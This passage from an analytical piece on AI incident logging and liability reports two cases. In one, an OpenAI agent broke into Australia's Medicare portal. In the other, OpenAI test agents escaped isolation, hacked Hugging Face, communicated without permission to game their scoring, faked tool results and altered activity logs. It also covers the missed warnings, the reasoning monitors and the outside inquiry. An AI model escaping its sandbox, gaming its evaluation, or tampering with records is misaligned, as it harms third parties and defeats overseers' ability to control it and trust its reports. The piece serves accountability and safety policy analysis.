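| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |

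The agent got in between about 4 and 5 a.m., so under the timing model a slow review could not have stopped it. OpenAI found the incident by going back over billions of training and evaluation runs, which was possible only because it still had the records after 54 days. A 30-day log like the one Anthropic requires of its customers would no longer have contained the evidence.

The records also helped establish what the agent hadn't done. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted data, or kept a way back in. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent had viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that weren't public. Much of this reassurance depends on OpenAI's reading of its own logs.

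OpenAI then took 29 days to tell the agency, and said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was necessary, but someone else could have used a security flaw in the portal in the meantime. OpenAI sent its warning to an address where the public reports security flaws. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable.

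The government was slow too. Its staff took about a day and a half to see the email, and the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

### What the Hugging Face logs established

A second incident had more serious effects and is much better documented publicly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) says that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says that Hugging Face announced the breach on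 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

The two companies identified the source by comparing records. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its logs, and an outside account that the agents had used. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

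Hugging Face had logs of the attack from the victim's side, and OpenAI had logs from the source. Matching the two would have been much harder if either company had deleted its records within a few days.

#### Warnings that didn't stop the test

OpenAI's records also revealed its own mistakes.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet | The significance doesn't reach the leaders who later handle the July response |
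| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Another alert reveals that agents have taken control of an internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline, and tests resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert points to unusual activity on internal accounts | OpenAI investigates and stops the test |

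Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as an account of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Monitoring produced an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the response to it failed.

OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they weren't running on this test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned while reviewing the incident to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour, and a detector adjusted after an incident should do well on that incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

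OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, and it means false alarms will interrupt legitimate research. Such interruptions are easier to accept inside a company than when a provider cuts off a paying customer.

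#### What the outside inquiry could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they learned from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Around 1,200 agents had taken part in unauthorised communication, and 700 had joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, and an unreleased model for most of the rest.

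Investigators couldn't have established those motives from server logs alone. Seeing only the actions, they might have concluded that the agents wanted to steal data. A model's written reasoning is still imperfect evidence, since it may not reflect everything that influenced the model's behaviour.

More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately faked, although the fakes were all tests that were easy to notice. Agents also altered some activity logs they could reach, but the investigators saw no successful change to the original source of the transcripts. Saltzer and Schroeder's worry that an attacker could undo the record of a break-in therefore applies to AI agents too. The investigation could rely on its transcripts largely because the agents could not reach the original source.

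Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two organisations to look only at 7 to 13 July. That excluded the warnings of May and June and the agents' activity inside OpenAI after 13 July. The investigators also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or confirm the claims in its report, which they hadn't seen before publication. They took no payment, but outsiders still have only OpenAI's explanation of why its staff let the test continue in June.

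According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and search their training data. Logs show what a model did on one occasion. By running the model again, investigators can test whether it would do the same in similar circumstances.

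Shavell's conditions mostly favour penalties after the event when the provider's own system does the harm. A company like OpenAI is easy to find, can pay large sums, and knows its systems better than a regulator does. But it may never face a claim. Australia hadn't noticed the Medicare breach, and Hugging Face hadn't identified its attacker, so both relied heavily on OpenAI's logs and its willingness to disclose their contents. A provider that kept fewer logs would have had less to disclose, so penalties alone could reward poor record-keeping. This is a reason to combine them with duties to keep logs and report incidents promptly. The EU's logging rules for high-risk systems will cover only part of this problem, and Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.
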